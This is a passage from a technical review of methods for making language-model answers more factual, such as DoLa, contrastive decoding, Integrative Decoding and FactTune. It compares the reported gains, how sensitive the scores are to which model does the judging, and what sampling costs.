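| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| TRACE-LD | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
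| Chain-of-thought | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |

None of the more elaborate decoding methods beat greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.3 scored higher than greedy decoding, but the interval for that difference on all 817 questions runs from −1.6 to +3.5, so the result does not establish a real improvement. It mainly shows how large an apparent gain can be when the setting being changed has little effect.

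The rows with 100 questions are especially unreliable. On the first 100 questions, TRACE-LD was 1 point ahead of greedy decoding and self-critique was 12 points ahead. On the full set, TRACE-LD was 2 points behind greedy decoding and self-critique was 3 points ahead.

Sun does not give intervals for DoLa, ITI or contrastive decoding, but they can be estimated roughly by assuming that each method changed the mark on about a fifth of questions, as TRACE-LD did on the full set. DoLa's interval on 200 questions would then extend about 6 points either side of −1. The margin would be about 9 points for ITI and contrastive decoding, which were tested on 100 questions. Even with margins this wide, the results rule out gains close to the original 12 points or more for DoLa and 32 for ITI on this model, at least for the versions tested, but they don't rule out a gain of a few points.

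Contrastive decoding made the model more cautious. As the strength of the contrast rose from 0.1 to 2.0, truthfulness rose from 84% to 93%, but informativeness fell from 76% to 42%. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. The 66% at the weakest setting is higher than greedy decoding's 59% in the table, so contrastive decoding may be able to score higher than it does in the table, if the two experiments used the same questions and judging instructions.

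*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also found that a simple baseline explained the gains from contrastive decoding, in this case for models that take images as well as text. Bendre and colleagues measured the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share was 57% with ordinary sampling, 57% and 52% with two contrastive methods, and 50% with greedy decoding. The contrastive methods use the same plausibility filter as DoLa, which brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues replaced one method's contrast with random noise of similar size, its share fell from 57% to 51%. Much the same explanation applies to DeLTa's gains on TriviaQA.

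Chain-of-thought prompting did far better than any decoding method in the table, and longer answers don't seem to explain the improvement. A version that asked for brief reasoning and a short answer scored 75%, and its responses averaged 245 characters, compared with 554 for greedy decoding. The standard version also gained 5.6 points on TriviaQA. Its effect was less consistent on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it gained 16 points on TriviaQA but lost slightly on TruthfulQA.

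The largest gain, 19.1 points on all 817 questions, came from prompting the model to act as a fact-checker. Sun leaves this prompt out of the main comparison because it includes an instruction to examine common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests.

### The same answers under three judges

To find out how much these results depended on the judge, Sun kept the answers fixed and replaced only the model that marked them.

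1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered all 817 questions with greedy decoding and then revised each answer. The experiment stored both texts.
2. Llama-3.3-70B marked each text for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer counted only if it passed on both.
3. Sun gave the same texts and the same grading rules to Qwen-235B and to GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model.
4. For each judge, Sun subtracted the score of the first answers from the score of the revisions.

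| Judge | First answers | Revisions | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

The score for greedy decoding fell from 61.1% to 39.4% when Astra judged the same answers. That drop of almost 22 points is larger than any difference between methods in the main comparison. Astra also scored the self-critique revisions lower than the greedy answers, by more than chance would explain. A judge that was simply stricter about everything would probably have kept self-critique ahead. Scores from papers with different judges are therefore not comparable, and even the direction of an effect within one paper may depend on the judge.

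The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. Three versions gave the same 100 greedy answers scores of 83%, 80% and 76%.

The result for TRACE-LD is more stable. Its difference from greedy decoding was −2.0 with the original marks, +1.0 when the same Llama judge marked the answers again, −1.5 under Qwen and −2.3 under Astra. All four intervals include zero, so none of the four shows a gain. In an earlier comparison on 100 questions, the adapter was 21 points behind under Qwen, but that gap now looks like chance or an error in that run.

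There are no human marks to show which judge is right. Astra is the most capable of the three and probably notices more factual errors, but a more capable judge does not always agree better with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges chose between pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. The correlation between a judge's and the users' rankings of nine chatbots ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for two other inexpensive models. Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model, reached 0.67. The users' votes reflect preference rather than accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about fact-checking. A majority vote of the five judges did not beat the best single judge, so adding judges does not fully solve the problem.

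Judges are much more reliable when they are given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to difficult exam questions. Average accuracy was 96.5%, although the researchers took most of the "true" labels from agreement among the judges, which inflates the figure. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that accept a wrong answer, differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. A judge with a 3.5% error rate can shift a score by 3.5 points if all its errors go the same way, which is about as much as the self-critique effect.

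### Why longer revisions divide the judges

Almost all the disagreement over self-critique comes from revisions that were longer than the first answer. The table shows the change in score, in points, by revision length.

| Revision | Number | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-235B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than the first answer | 382 | −1.0 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Longer than the first answer | 408 | +7.1 | +4.2 | −7.4 |

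The program had allowed up to 128 tokens for a first answer and 256 for a revision. As a result, 595 of the first answers stopped in the middle of a sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. This put the greedy baseline at a disadvantage unrelated to self-critique, so part of the original 3-point gain may come from letting the model finish its answers.

The same extra length could lower a revision's score under a strict judge. The grading rules count an answer as untruthful if it contains any false claim, so each added claim is another chance for the answer to fail. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with three claims is entirely true 73% of the time, and one with six claims only 53% of the time. A judge that catches most errors would mark down many of the longer answers, while a more lenient one might miss the errors and give credit for the complete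 explanation.

Sun offers this as a hypothesis, and it fits the data well. The Llama and Astra scores differed mainly on truthfulness, which rose by 3.5 points under Llama and fell by 3.4 under Astra. But many of the longer revisions contained phrases such as "Here is the revised answer", so length is not the only possible cause. Scoring each claim separately, as FActScore does, would help identify the cause.

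Some judges also favor answers just for being longer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added harmless padding to answers and measured bias toward the padded version. The bias was 0.55 for a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for stronger ones.

Length and refusals also affected TRACE-LD's results. On 200 questions, its answers averaged 55 tokens, against 31 for greedy decoding, and it rarely refused. It scored half a point higher than greedy decoding overall because it answered more questions, but 2.7 points lower when Sun excluded the questions that greedy decoding had declined.

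### Training on the test questions

TRACE-LD gained 7.5 points when its training data included about 27% of the TruthfulQA questions. When trained on HaluEval instead, which has no overlap with TruthfulQA, it lost 2.0 points on the full test. The first version had probably memorized some of the answers.

A follow-up experiment does not fit the memorization explanation. Sun trained a simpler adapter, which used only the logits, with different amounts of overlap between the training and test questions, and tested it on 200 questions. Without overlap, the adapter raised the score by 1.5 points when trained on HaluEval and by 1.0 when trained on other TruthfulQA questions. With 5% overlap the score did not change, and with 27% it fell by 1.5 points. If memorization were the main cause, the score should have risen with the overlap.

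These differences are too small to show that overlap does harm, and the full adapter may memorize more than the simpler one. But the two original runs also used different training data, so Sun does not attribute the whole 9.5-point difference to overlap. Isolating the effect of overlap would require training the full adapter on sets that differ only in whether they include test questions. The result is still a good reason to distrust gains from a method trained on part of its own test set.

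### How far the results extend

Sun reimplemented DoLa and ITI because the official code doesn't support Llama 3, so a mistake in the new code could have lowered the two methods' scores. The models that answered the questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are small and date from 2024, and current models may respond differently. Chain-of-thought's large advantage rests on a single judge, and no other judge can mark its answers because their text is lost.

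Other researchers have found gains for DoLa on some instruction-tuned models. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* tested the DoLa implementation in the Hugging Face software library, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 13.9 points on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 13.7 on Gemma-2-9B-it, but lowered it by 7.6 on GLM-4-9B-chat. Much of the two gains came from more informative answers, and truthfulness alone rose by 7 to 8 points. On LongFact, which tests long answers, DoLa changed precision by less than a point on all five models tested.

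DoLa can therefore help some instruction-tuned models on TruthfulQA, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the test used one judge and reported no confidence intervals. Sun's results are good evidence that the large early gains don't carry over to a model like Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only weak evidence against small gains, and they don't show that decoding methods fail in general. Anyone who wants to use a decoding method should first compare it with greedy decoding and a lower temperature on the same model, with equal limits on answer length and more than one judge.

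## Writing one answer from many samples: Integrative Decoding

DoLa and ITI adjust a single run of the model. Another approach is to run the model several times on the same prompt and keep what the runs have in common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed how well this works when every answer is a number or a short phrase. They had a model reason its way to an answer 40 times, discarded the reasoning, and took the answer that came up most often:

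$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer matches $a$ and 0 otherwise. Majority voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for that sample gave nearly the same accuracy (74.1%), because these probabilities were similar. Majority voting helped much less on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, raising accuracy from 79.0% to 80.7%.

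Majority voting fails for a biography because two biographies of the same politician almost never match word for word, so ten samples would get one vote each. If each sample contains an error found in none of the others, choosing any whole sample also keeps at least one error that comparison with the other nine could have revealed.

### Three ways to compare long answers

The simplest solution is to ask the model which sample agrees best with the others. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) did this with eight samples in one prompt in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. On GSM8K, the method nearly matched majority voting (90.2% against 90.4% with PaLM 2-L). On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 79.8% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

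A model may favor a sample because of its position in the list. Chen and colleagues shuffled the samples five times and the scores barely changed, but this doesn't rule out position bias, because the average score would also stay the same if the model always picked the first sample. PaLM 2-L did about five points better than a random choice, so it must have compared the samples to some extent. Later researchers found that other models often picked the first sample. Samples are also harder to compare in a longer list, and accuracy on GSM8K fell when Chen and colleagues used 16 samples.

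In *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, Malon and Zhu (2024) build an answer one sentence at a time. Their program samples five candidates for the next sentence and counts how many of the five contain each word. It keeps the candidate whose words have the highest average count, then samples the following sentence as a continuation of it. Suppose three candidates read "She was born in Leeds" and two read "She was born in York". The first four words each count 5, so the Leeds sentence scores (20 + 3)/5 = 4.6 and the York sentence 4.4. The town changes the score by only 0.2, and a correct sentence with unusual wording would score lower than both.

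Malon and Zhu tested this method only on summaries of news articles, which are checked against the article rather than against facts about the world. On one set of articles, human raters found no error in 74.7% of the sentences Llama 2 wrote with this method, compared with 69.0% with beam search. On the second set, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%.

A third method, Atomic Self-Consistency, merges the parts that recur across samples. In *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations*, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) drew 50 samples per question, split them into sentences, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They dropped groups below a certain size, took the longest sentence from each remaining group, and had the model combine these sentences into one answer.

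On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, this raised ChatGPT's precision from 21.4% to 23.0% and its recall from 13.8% to 20.5%. Picking groups at random instead of by size cut precision to 11.9%, so agreement was useful. On ASQA, which has ambiguous questions with longer answers, the share of expected facts in the answer rose from 37.1% to 44.1%. But random groups reached 42.6%, so most of that gain came from merging more sentences. This measure also does not penalize false additions.

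Taking the longest sentence can also let in details that few samples support. If seven samples state that a politician was born in Leeds and an eighth adds "in 1961", the program may put all eight sentences in one group and keep the longest, including the date that only one sample supports.

### How Integrative Decoding works

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, combine the samples without splitting or comparing any text.

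1. The program samples $k$ complete answers, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, to a prompt $x$.
2. It builds $k$ new prompts. Each contains the question, one of the sampled answers, and the question again, with an instruction to answer it once more.
3. It runs the model on all $k$ prompts in parallel, and each copy gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. For each possible token, it adds up the log probabilities from all the copies and picks the token with the highest total.
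5. It appends that token to every copy and returns to step 3.

The token at position $t$ is therefore

$$\hat y_t = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p\,(v \mid x, r_j, x, \hat y_{<t}),$$

where $\hat y_{<t}$ is the text written so far. All the copies end up with the same text, which is the final answer.

The method rests on an assumption about how a model behaves after reading an earlier answer:

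$$\log p\,(y \mid x, r_j, x) \;\propto\; \bar f(y, r_j) + \alpha\, G(x, y).$$

Here $\bar f(y, r_j)$ measures how far the sample $r_j$ supports the statements in a new answer $y$, $G$ measures how well $y$ reads as a reply to the question, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The model should therefore give a higher probability to an answer that agrees with the sample in its prompt and still makes sense. Adding the log probabilities over all the samples should then favor an answer that agrees with as many of them as possible.

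Cheng and colleagues justify this by noting that language models are known to follow the text in their prompts. To check the result, they had GPT-4 Turbo rate from 0 to 1 how well an answer agreed with eight samples. For LLaMA-3, an ordinary sample scored 0.63 and an answer from Integrative Decoding scored 0.68. The method had the highest agreement on all six models tested, but the increases were modest. Choosing one token at a time is a further approximation, since it may miss the answer with the highest total.

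The following example has three copies and two possible tokens.

| Token | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.030 | −3.51 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.096 | −2.34 |

Adding log probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so B wins because the third copy makes it much more likely than A and the other two still give it a reasonable probability. In a vote, A would win by two copies to one. Each copy has less influence when there are more of them. If fifteen copies each make A twice as likely as B, a sixteenth has to make B more than $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times as likely as A for B to win.

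Samples can agree in meaning without using the same words. A copy whose sample contains "a native of Leeds" can still give "Leeds" a high probability after "was born in". The final answer may also include a claim that appears in none of the samples, because nothing restricts the model to their content. And if every sample contains the same error, every copy will tend to make that error more likely in the final answer.

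In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters listed five achievements of the computer scientist David Parnas. With greedy decoding, three of the five were false, including a "causality criterion" for software design. With Integrative Decoding, all five were marked correct, but they were vaguer, such as that Parnas had advanced the theory of software architecture by emphasizing clear structure and organization. A judge that marks each statement true or false doesn't penalize vagueness, so some of the method's gains may come from vaguer claims.

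### Results on biographies and TruthfulQA

The biography test covers 250 computer scientists and is simpler than FActScore. The model lists five achievements for each person, and GPT-4 checks each one against information from Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues used 122 of the scientists to choose the number of samples (up to 16) and the other 128 for the results. The table gives the percentage of correct achievements.

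| Model | Greedy | DoLa | Universal Self-Consistency | Integrative Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 16.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 26.6 | 27.1 | 27.9 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 29.1 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37.2 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 52.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | 28.7 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 36.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.4 points, for LLaMA-3, is the largest of the six, and the average is about 8. For LLaMA-2 the method added only about eight correct achievements across all 128 people, which could easily be chance. DoLa barely changed the results for either model. Even with Integrative Decoding, well over half of the achievements LLaMA-3 listed were false.

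Cheng and colleagues suggest that stronger models benefit more. In further tests on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the gains generally grew with model size. This makes sense if agreement helps only when true claims recur more often than false ones, because a model that knows almost nothing about a scientist will produce samples with few true claims in common.

On TruthfulQA, Integrative Decoding raised the share of truthful answers by 4 to 10 points on all six models, and the answers stayed about as informative or became more so. Three students also marked 128 of LLaMA-3's answers by hand. They judged 65.6% of the answers from Integrative Decoding truthful, compared with 64.1% for self-reflection. Self-reflection puts all the samples in one prompt and asks the model to write a new answer from the facts in them. Cheng and colleagues call their method significantly better than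 its rivals, but it beat self-reflection by only two answers in this test.

### Long answers: more true claims, few errors removed

LongFact is a harder test for methods that combine samples, because its answers often exceed a thousand tokens. The table compares greedy decoding and Integrative Decoding with fine-grained self-consistency, which asks the model to extract what the samples share and write a new answer from it. Each cell shows precision, then recall at 128, both in percent.

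| Model | Greedy | Fine-grained self-consistency | Integrative Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 88.1 / 75.6 | 88.0 / 64.0 | 89.0 / 77.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 90.0 / 70.7 | 92.5 / 47.3 | 92.2 / 77.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.2 / 61.1 | 91.3 / 57.8 | 91.8 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 90.0 / 57.1 | 91.3 / 38.6 | 91.7 / 64.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7 / 58.3 | 95.8 / 50.4 | 97.1 / 69.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.2 / 62.7 | 90.3 / 38.4 | 89.2 / 66.4 |

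Fine-grained self-consistency lowered recall on all six models, by more than 18 points on three of them, and self-reflection lowered it on five. When a model summarizes what several long answers share, it seems to leave out a lot of true information. Integrative Decoding writes a full answer from the start, and it had higher precision and recall than greedy decoding on all six models.

The headline gain on LongFact, 8.5 points in Gemma 2's F1 score, is again the best of the six, and most of it comes from recall. Converting the percentages into numbers of claims shows that Integrative Decoding added an average of about eight true claims per answer and removed slightly less than one false claim. The conversion is approximate because recall is capped at 128 claims, but it suggests that the method mainly makes long answers more complete and leaves nearly as many errors as before.

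The scoring is also weaker on LongFact than on biographies. GPT-4 judged each claim without search results or reference text, so the results depend on GPT-4's stored knowledge. It may accept a false claim that many models repeat, and agreement across samples favors such claims too.

### Larger models and consensus graphs

In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) tested a different way of merging samples, using six models that included Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Their method, ConGrs ("consensus graphs"), relies on chat-tuned models' tendency to write similar answers each time.

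The program draws five samples and aligns them with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. This finds the stretches of text that all five samples share. A biography has on average seven such stretches of about eight words each. Where the samples differ, a helper model, GPT-4.1 mini, groups alternatives with the same meaning, and the program keeps any text that a chosen share of the samples support. The helper model then fixes the grammar, or declines to answer if the remaining text is too fragmented.

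On biographies, ConGrs gave a better trade-off between precision and the number of true claims than Atomic Self-Consistency. Ghosh and colleagues also compared ConGrs with Uncertainty-Aware Decoding, an earlier method that uses a helper model to split the samples into claims, on biographies of 25 people. ConGrs produced 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims per biography, while Uncertainty-Aware Decoding produced 27.3 true and 20.8 false. ConGrs therefore made less than half as many false claims, but also almost a third fewer true ones. It used 82% fewer helper-model tokens.

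Refusals can raise the precision scores, because when a method declines to write a biography, Ghosh and colleagues count its precision for that person as 100% and its number of true claims as zero. A method that averages 70% on 90 people and declines the other ten would score 73%. ConGrs does seem to decline when the samples are less accurate. Qwen2.5-72B's samples had an average precision of 68%, but only 31% for the people on whom ConGrs declined. The size of the best gain is unclear, because the abstract gives it as 31% and the introduction as 56%.

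Disagreement among samples was especially useful for questions with a false premise. Llama-3.3-70B normally answered 62% of these questions instead of pointing out the problem. When ConGrs kept only text that at least half of the samples supported, this fell to 27%. The main comparison does not include Integrative Decoding, so it is unclear which method works better on models of this size.

### What sampling costs

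Cheng and colleagues timed several methods on LLaMA-3 with one A100 graphics card, using short TruthfulQA answers. Most of the methods, including Integrative Decoding, used four samples. The table gives the time per token of the final answer, including time spent on intermediate text.

| Method | Time relative to greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 9 |
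| Integrative Decoding | 11 |
| Self-reflection | 19 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 19 |
| Self-endorsement (checks each claim against the other samples) | 71 to 82 |

With four samples, Integrative Decoding generates four answers and then runs four copies to write the final one. This takes roughly as much computation as eight ordinary answers, plus some extra for the longer prompts. With 16 samples, the number used on LongFact, it would take as much as 32. With enough hardware, the samples can run in parallel, and so can the copies, so the user's wait need not grow as much, though the total computation stays the same.

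Integrative Decoding also needs the model's probabilities for every candidate token at every step, so in practice mostly only people who run the model themselves can use it. Universal and Atomic Self-Consistency need only the model's text output.

More samples help some methods more than others. On biographies, the accuracy of Integrative Decoding rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from 8 to 16 added about as much as going from 4 to 8. Universal Self-Consistency and self-reflection did not improve reliably with more samples, and they often got worse on weaker models such as LLaMA-2. Thirukovalluru and colleagues found that Atomic Self-Consistency stopped improving after about 20 samples, at about the point where the entropy over its groups stopped rising. They therefore suggest using the entropy to decide when to stop sampling.

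Gao and colleagues' Decoding Memory Pipeline sped up sampling on short questions by reusing computation where samples begin the same way. In one test on Llama-2-7B, this reuse skipped 57% of the steps without affecting error detection. Choosing filler words less randomly and reusing tokens that the model was already confident about raised the figure to 67%. Storing the earlier steps takes extra memory.

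The savings would probably be much smaller for biographies. Short answers often share an opening such as "The capital of Brazil is", but two biographies usually diverge early, and after the first different token the program cannot reuse the stored steps. Reusing steps would also save little in the second half of Integrative Decoding, where every copy has a different sampled answer in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues suggest combining the copies only at difficult tokens, which would reduce the computation in that half, but they have not tested this.

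## Training a model on its own agreement across samples: FactTune

Integrative Decoding must draw new samples for every question. An alternative is to measure agreement once, on a set of training prompts, and adjust the model's weights to favor claims on which its samples agree.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, an early method of this kind. Its two variants differ only in how they score a text. FactTune-MC (for "model confidence") uses agreement across samples, while FactTune-FS uses FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Comparing the two shows what the method loses without an outside source.

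### From sampled biographies to preference pairs

FactTune-MC works as follows.

1. Llama-1-7B writes ten short biographies of a person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into atomic claims.
3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question. "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The shorter "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" would also allow answers such as "basketball", which would lower agreement for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.
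4. Llama-1-7B answers each question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match. The share in the largest group is the claim's agreement score.
5. The average over all the claims is the biography's score.
6. For any two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score becomes the preferred text. Ten biographies give 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, less any ties.
7. DPO fine-tunes the model on these preference pairs.

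With 296 people in the training set, this gives up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels. A second dataset has six questions on each of 150 medical conditions and six answers to each question, for up to 13,500 pairs. Sampling still takes a lot of compute. Llama-1 averaged about 26 claims per biography in the tests, and at that rate step 4 requires roughly 5,000 short answers per person, though this sampling is done only once.

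Step 4 measures whether the model answers the question consistently, but it doesn't compare that answer with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flutist and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still gets a score of 1. Comparing the claim with the largest group of answers would catch this kind of error.

The scores also come from Llama-1 in every experiment, so Llama-2 learned from Llama-1's agreement across samples rather than its own.

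### What DPO does with a pair

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model directly on preference pairs. The older approach first fits a separate reward model to the preferences, then runs reinforcement learning against it. For a prompt $x$, write $\Delta(y)$ for the change that training has made to the log probability of a text $y$:

$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

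Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the text, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training. If $y_w$ is the preferred text and $y_l$ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big),$$

averaged over all pairs. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

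The loss falls when $\Delta$ is larger for the preferred text than for the rejected one. At the start of training both values are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred biography ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The term in parentheses is then 0.46, and the loss falls to about 0.49.

Each preference pair shows which text scored higher but not by how much, so DPO treats scores of 0.71 and 0.70 the same as 0.90 and 0.40. DPO also acts on whole texts, so it makes false claims in the preferred biography more likely along with the true ones. This effect should average out over thousands of pairs, as long as false claims appear more often in the rejected texts.

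### Results on biographies and medical questions

Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were not in the training data. The baseline is the same model fine-tuned on the sampled texts without preferences. Each cell gives the number of correct facts per text, followed by the number of errors.

| Model and task | Baseline | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
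| Llama-1, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

In biographies written by Llama-2, training on agreement across samples (FactTune-MC) removed as many errors as training on checks against Wikipedia (FactTune-FS). But FactTune-MC also lost about one correct fact per biography, while FactTune-FS gained almost five. On medical questions answered by Llama-1, FactTune-MC slightly increased the number of errors, though it added more correct facts than errors.

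The paper's headline result is that FactTune-FS has a 58% lower error rate on biographies than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The share of false claims falls from 25.2% to 10.5%. FactTune-MC reaches 15.4%, a 39% reduction from Llama-2-Chat.

FactTune-FS has an advantage in these tests because its training used the same measure. Human raters confirmed the gain, judging 58% of the facts correct in the Llama-1 baseline's biographies and 85% in those written with FactTune-FS. Tian and colleagues did not report a human check of FactTune-MC, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

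The FactTune experiments also tested DoLa on the baseline models. It did nearly as well as FactTune-MC on Llama-1 biographies, with 11.75 correct facts and 3.84 errors, but on Llama-2 it raised the number of errors to 5.84. This fits the later finding that DoLa works on Llama-1 but few other models.

FactTune-MC also improved the biographies written by Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already tuned for chat. Correct facts rose from 19.03 to 20.91, and errors fell from 6.41 to 4.84. On medical questions, the model's errors rose slightly, from 5.50 to 5.69.

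### Why averaging favors safer text

FactTune-MC loses correct facts on most rows, as one would expect from averaging scores over claims. A biography whose three claims have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 averages 0.7, while one with two claims at 0.9 each averages 0.9, so the shorter biography ranks higher. If the scores are good estimates of each claim's chance of being true, the longer biography contains 2.1 true claims on average and the shorter one 1.8.

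A reader may still prefer the second text because it averages 0.2 false claims, compared with 0.9 in the first. The actual tradeoff was favorable on Llama-2 biographies, where FactTune-MC wrote about four fewer claims per text, roughly three of which would have been false.

Averaging doesn't always shorten texts. FActScore is also an average over claims, yet FactTune-FS made Llama-2's biographies longer. Tian and colleagues noticed that both variants wrote simpler, more direct sentences and that some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

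### The case that agreement entrenches errors

The main objection to FactTune-MC concerns errors that a model makes consistently. It has four premises.

1. The reward for a claim depends only on agreement among samples.
2. If a model gives the same false answer in all 20 samples, the claim gets the full score of 1. A true claim on which 14 of 20 samples agree gets 0.7.
3. DPO makes the higher-scoring text more likely.
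4. Some biographies in the training set contain a repeated false claim that others of the same person leave out.

Training will therefore sometimes make a false claim more likely. Suppose two biographies share two true claims that score 0.9 and 0.8. One adds the repeated error, which scores 1.0, and the other adds the true claim that scores 0.7. Their averages are 0.9 and 0.8, so training favors the biography with the error.

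The first two premises hold by construction. The third is what DPO aims for, though its effect on any one claim is indirect. The fourth limits the damage, because an error that appears in all ten biographies adds the same score to each and affects the preference only through differences in length. The harm also depends on how often models repeat an error in every sample, which varies with the model and the questions.

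Errors on which the samples only partly agree may matter more. If 12 of 20 samples name the wrong town and the rest name the right one, the question scores 0.6, and training can push the model toward the wrong town. Once every sample names the wrong town, sampling can no longer reveal the error.

The usual reply is that agreement and truth go together often enough for training to help on average. FactTune's results support this, since FactTune-MC lowered the error rate in all four rows of the table. But they cannot settle the objection, because entrenched errors would show up mainly in biographies of the 296 people used for training, and the main results cover only people who did not appear in training. The model cannot have learned facts about the test people from the pairs, so it must have learned something more general, such as leaving out low-confidence details.

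### Evidence from label-free reinforcement learning

Research on reasoning has since tested the same idea on a much larger scale. In label-free reinforcement learning, a program samples several answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the samples that match it. Most of this work uses math problems, whose short final answers are easy to group.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard math test rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training without labels. A gain this large is surprising if training only teaches a model to repeat its most common answer to each question.

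They attribute this to the model learning from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel, while the correct labels push in a common direction.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority-vote labels with the update from true labels. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. After a correction for noise, the cosine was about 1 on all five models. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still improved the model's expected accuracy on 82% of them.

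Errors in the labels cancel out only if they are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, the direction of the update did not change. Flipping the same share by a fixed rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, ruined it. For this reason, they expect majority voting to fail on widely held misconceptions. Training with true labels still gave better results on new questions.

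It is unclear how far this carries over to biographies. Math problems share methods, so learning from one can correct a model's answers to another, but learning one politician's birthplace doesn't help it with anyone else's. A model can learn a general habit, such as leaving out doubtful details, from some biographies and apply it to others, but correcting a particular false fact probably won't fix errors about other people.

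#### When the vote feeds on itself

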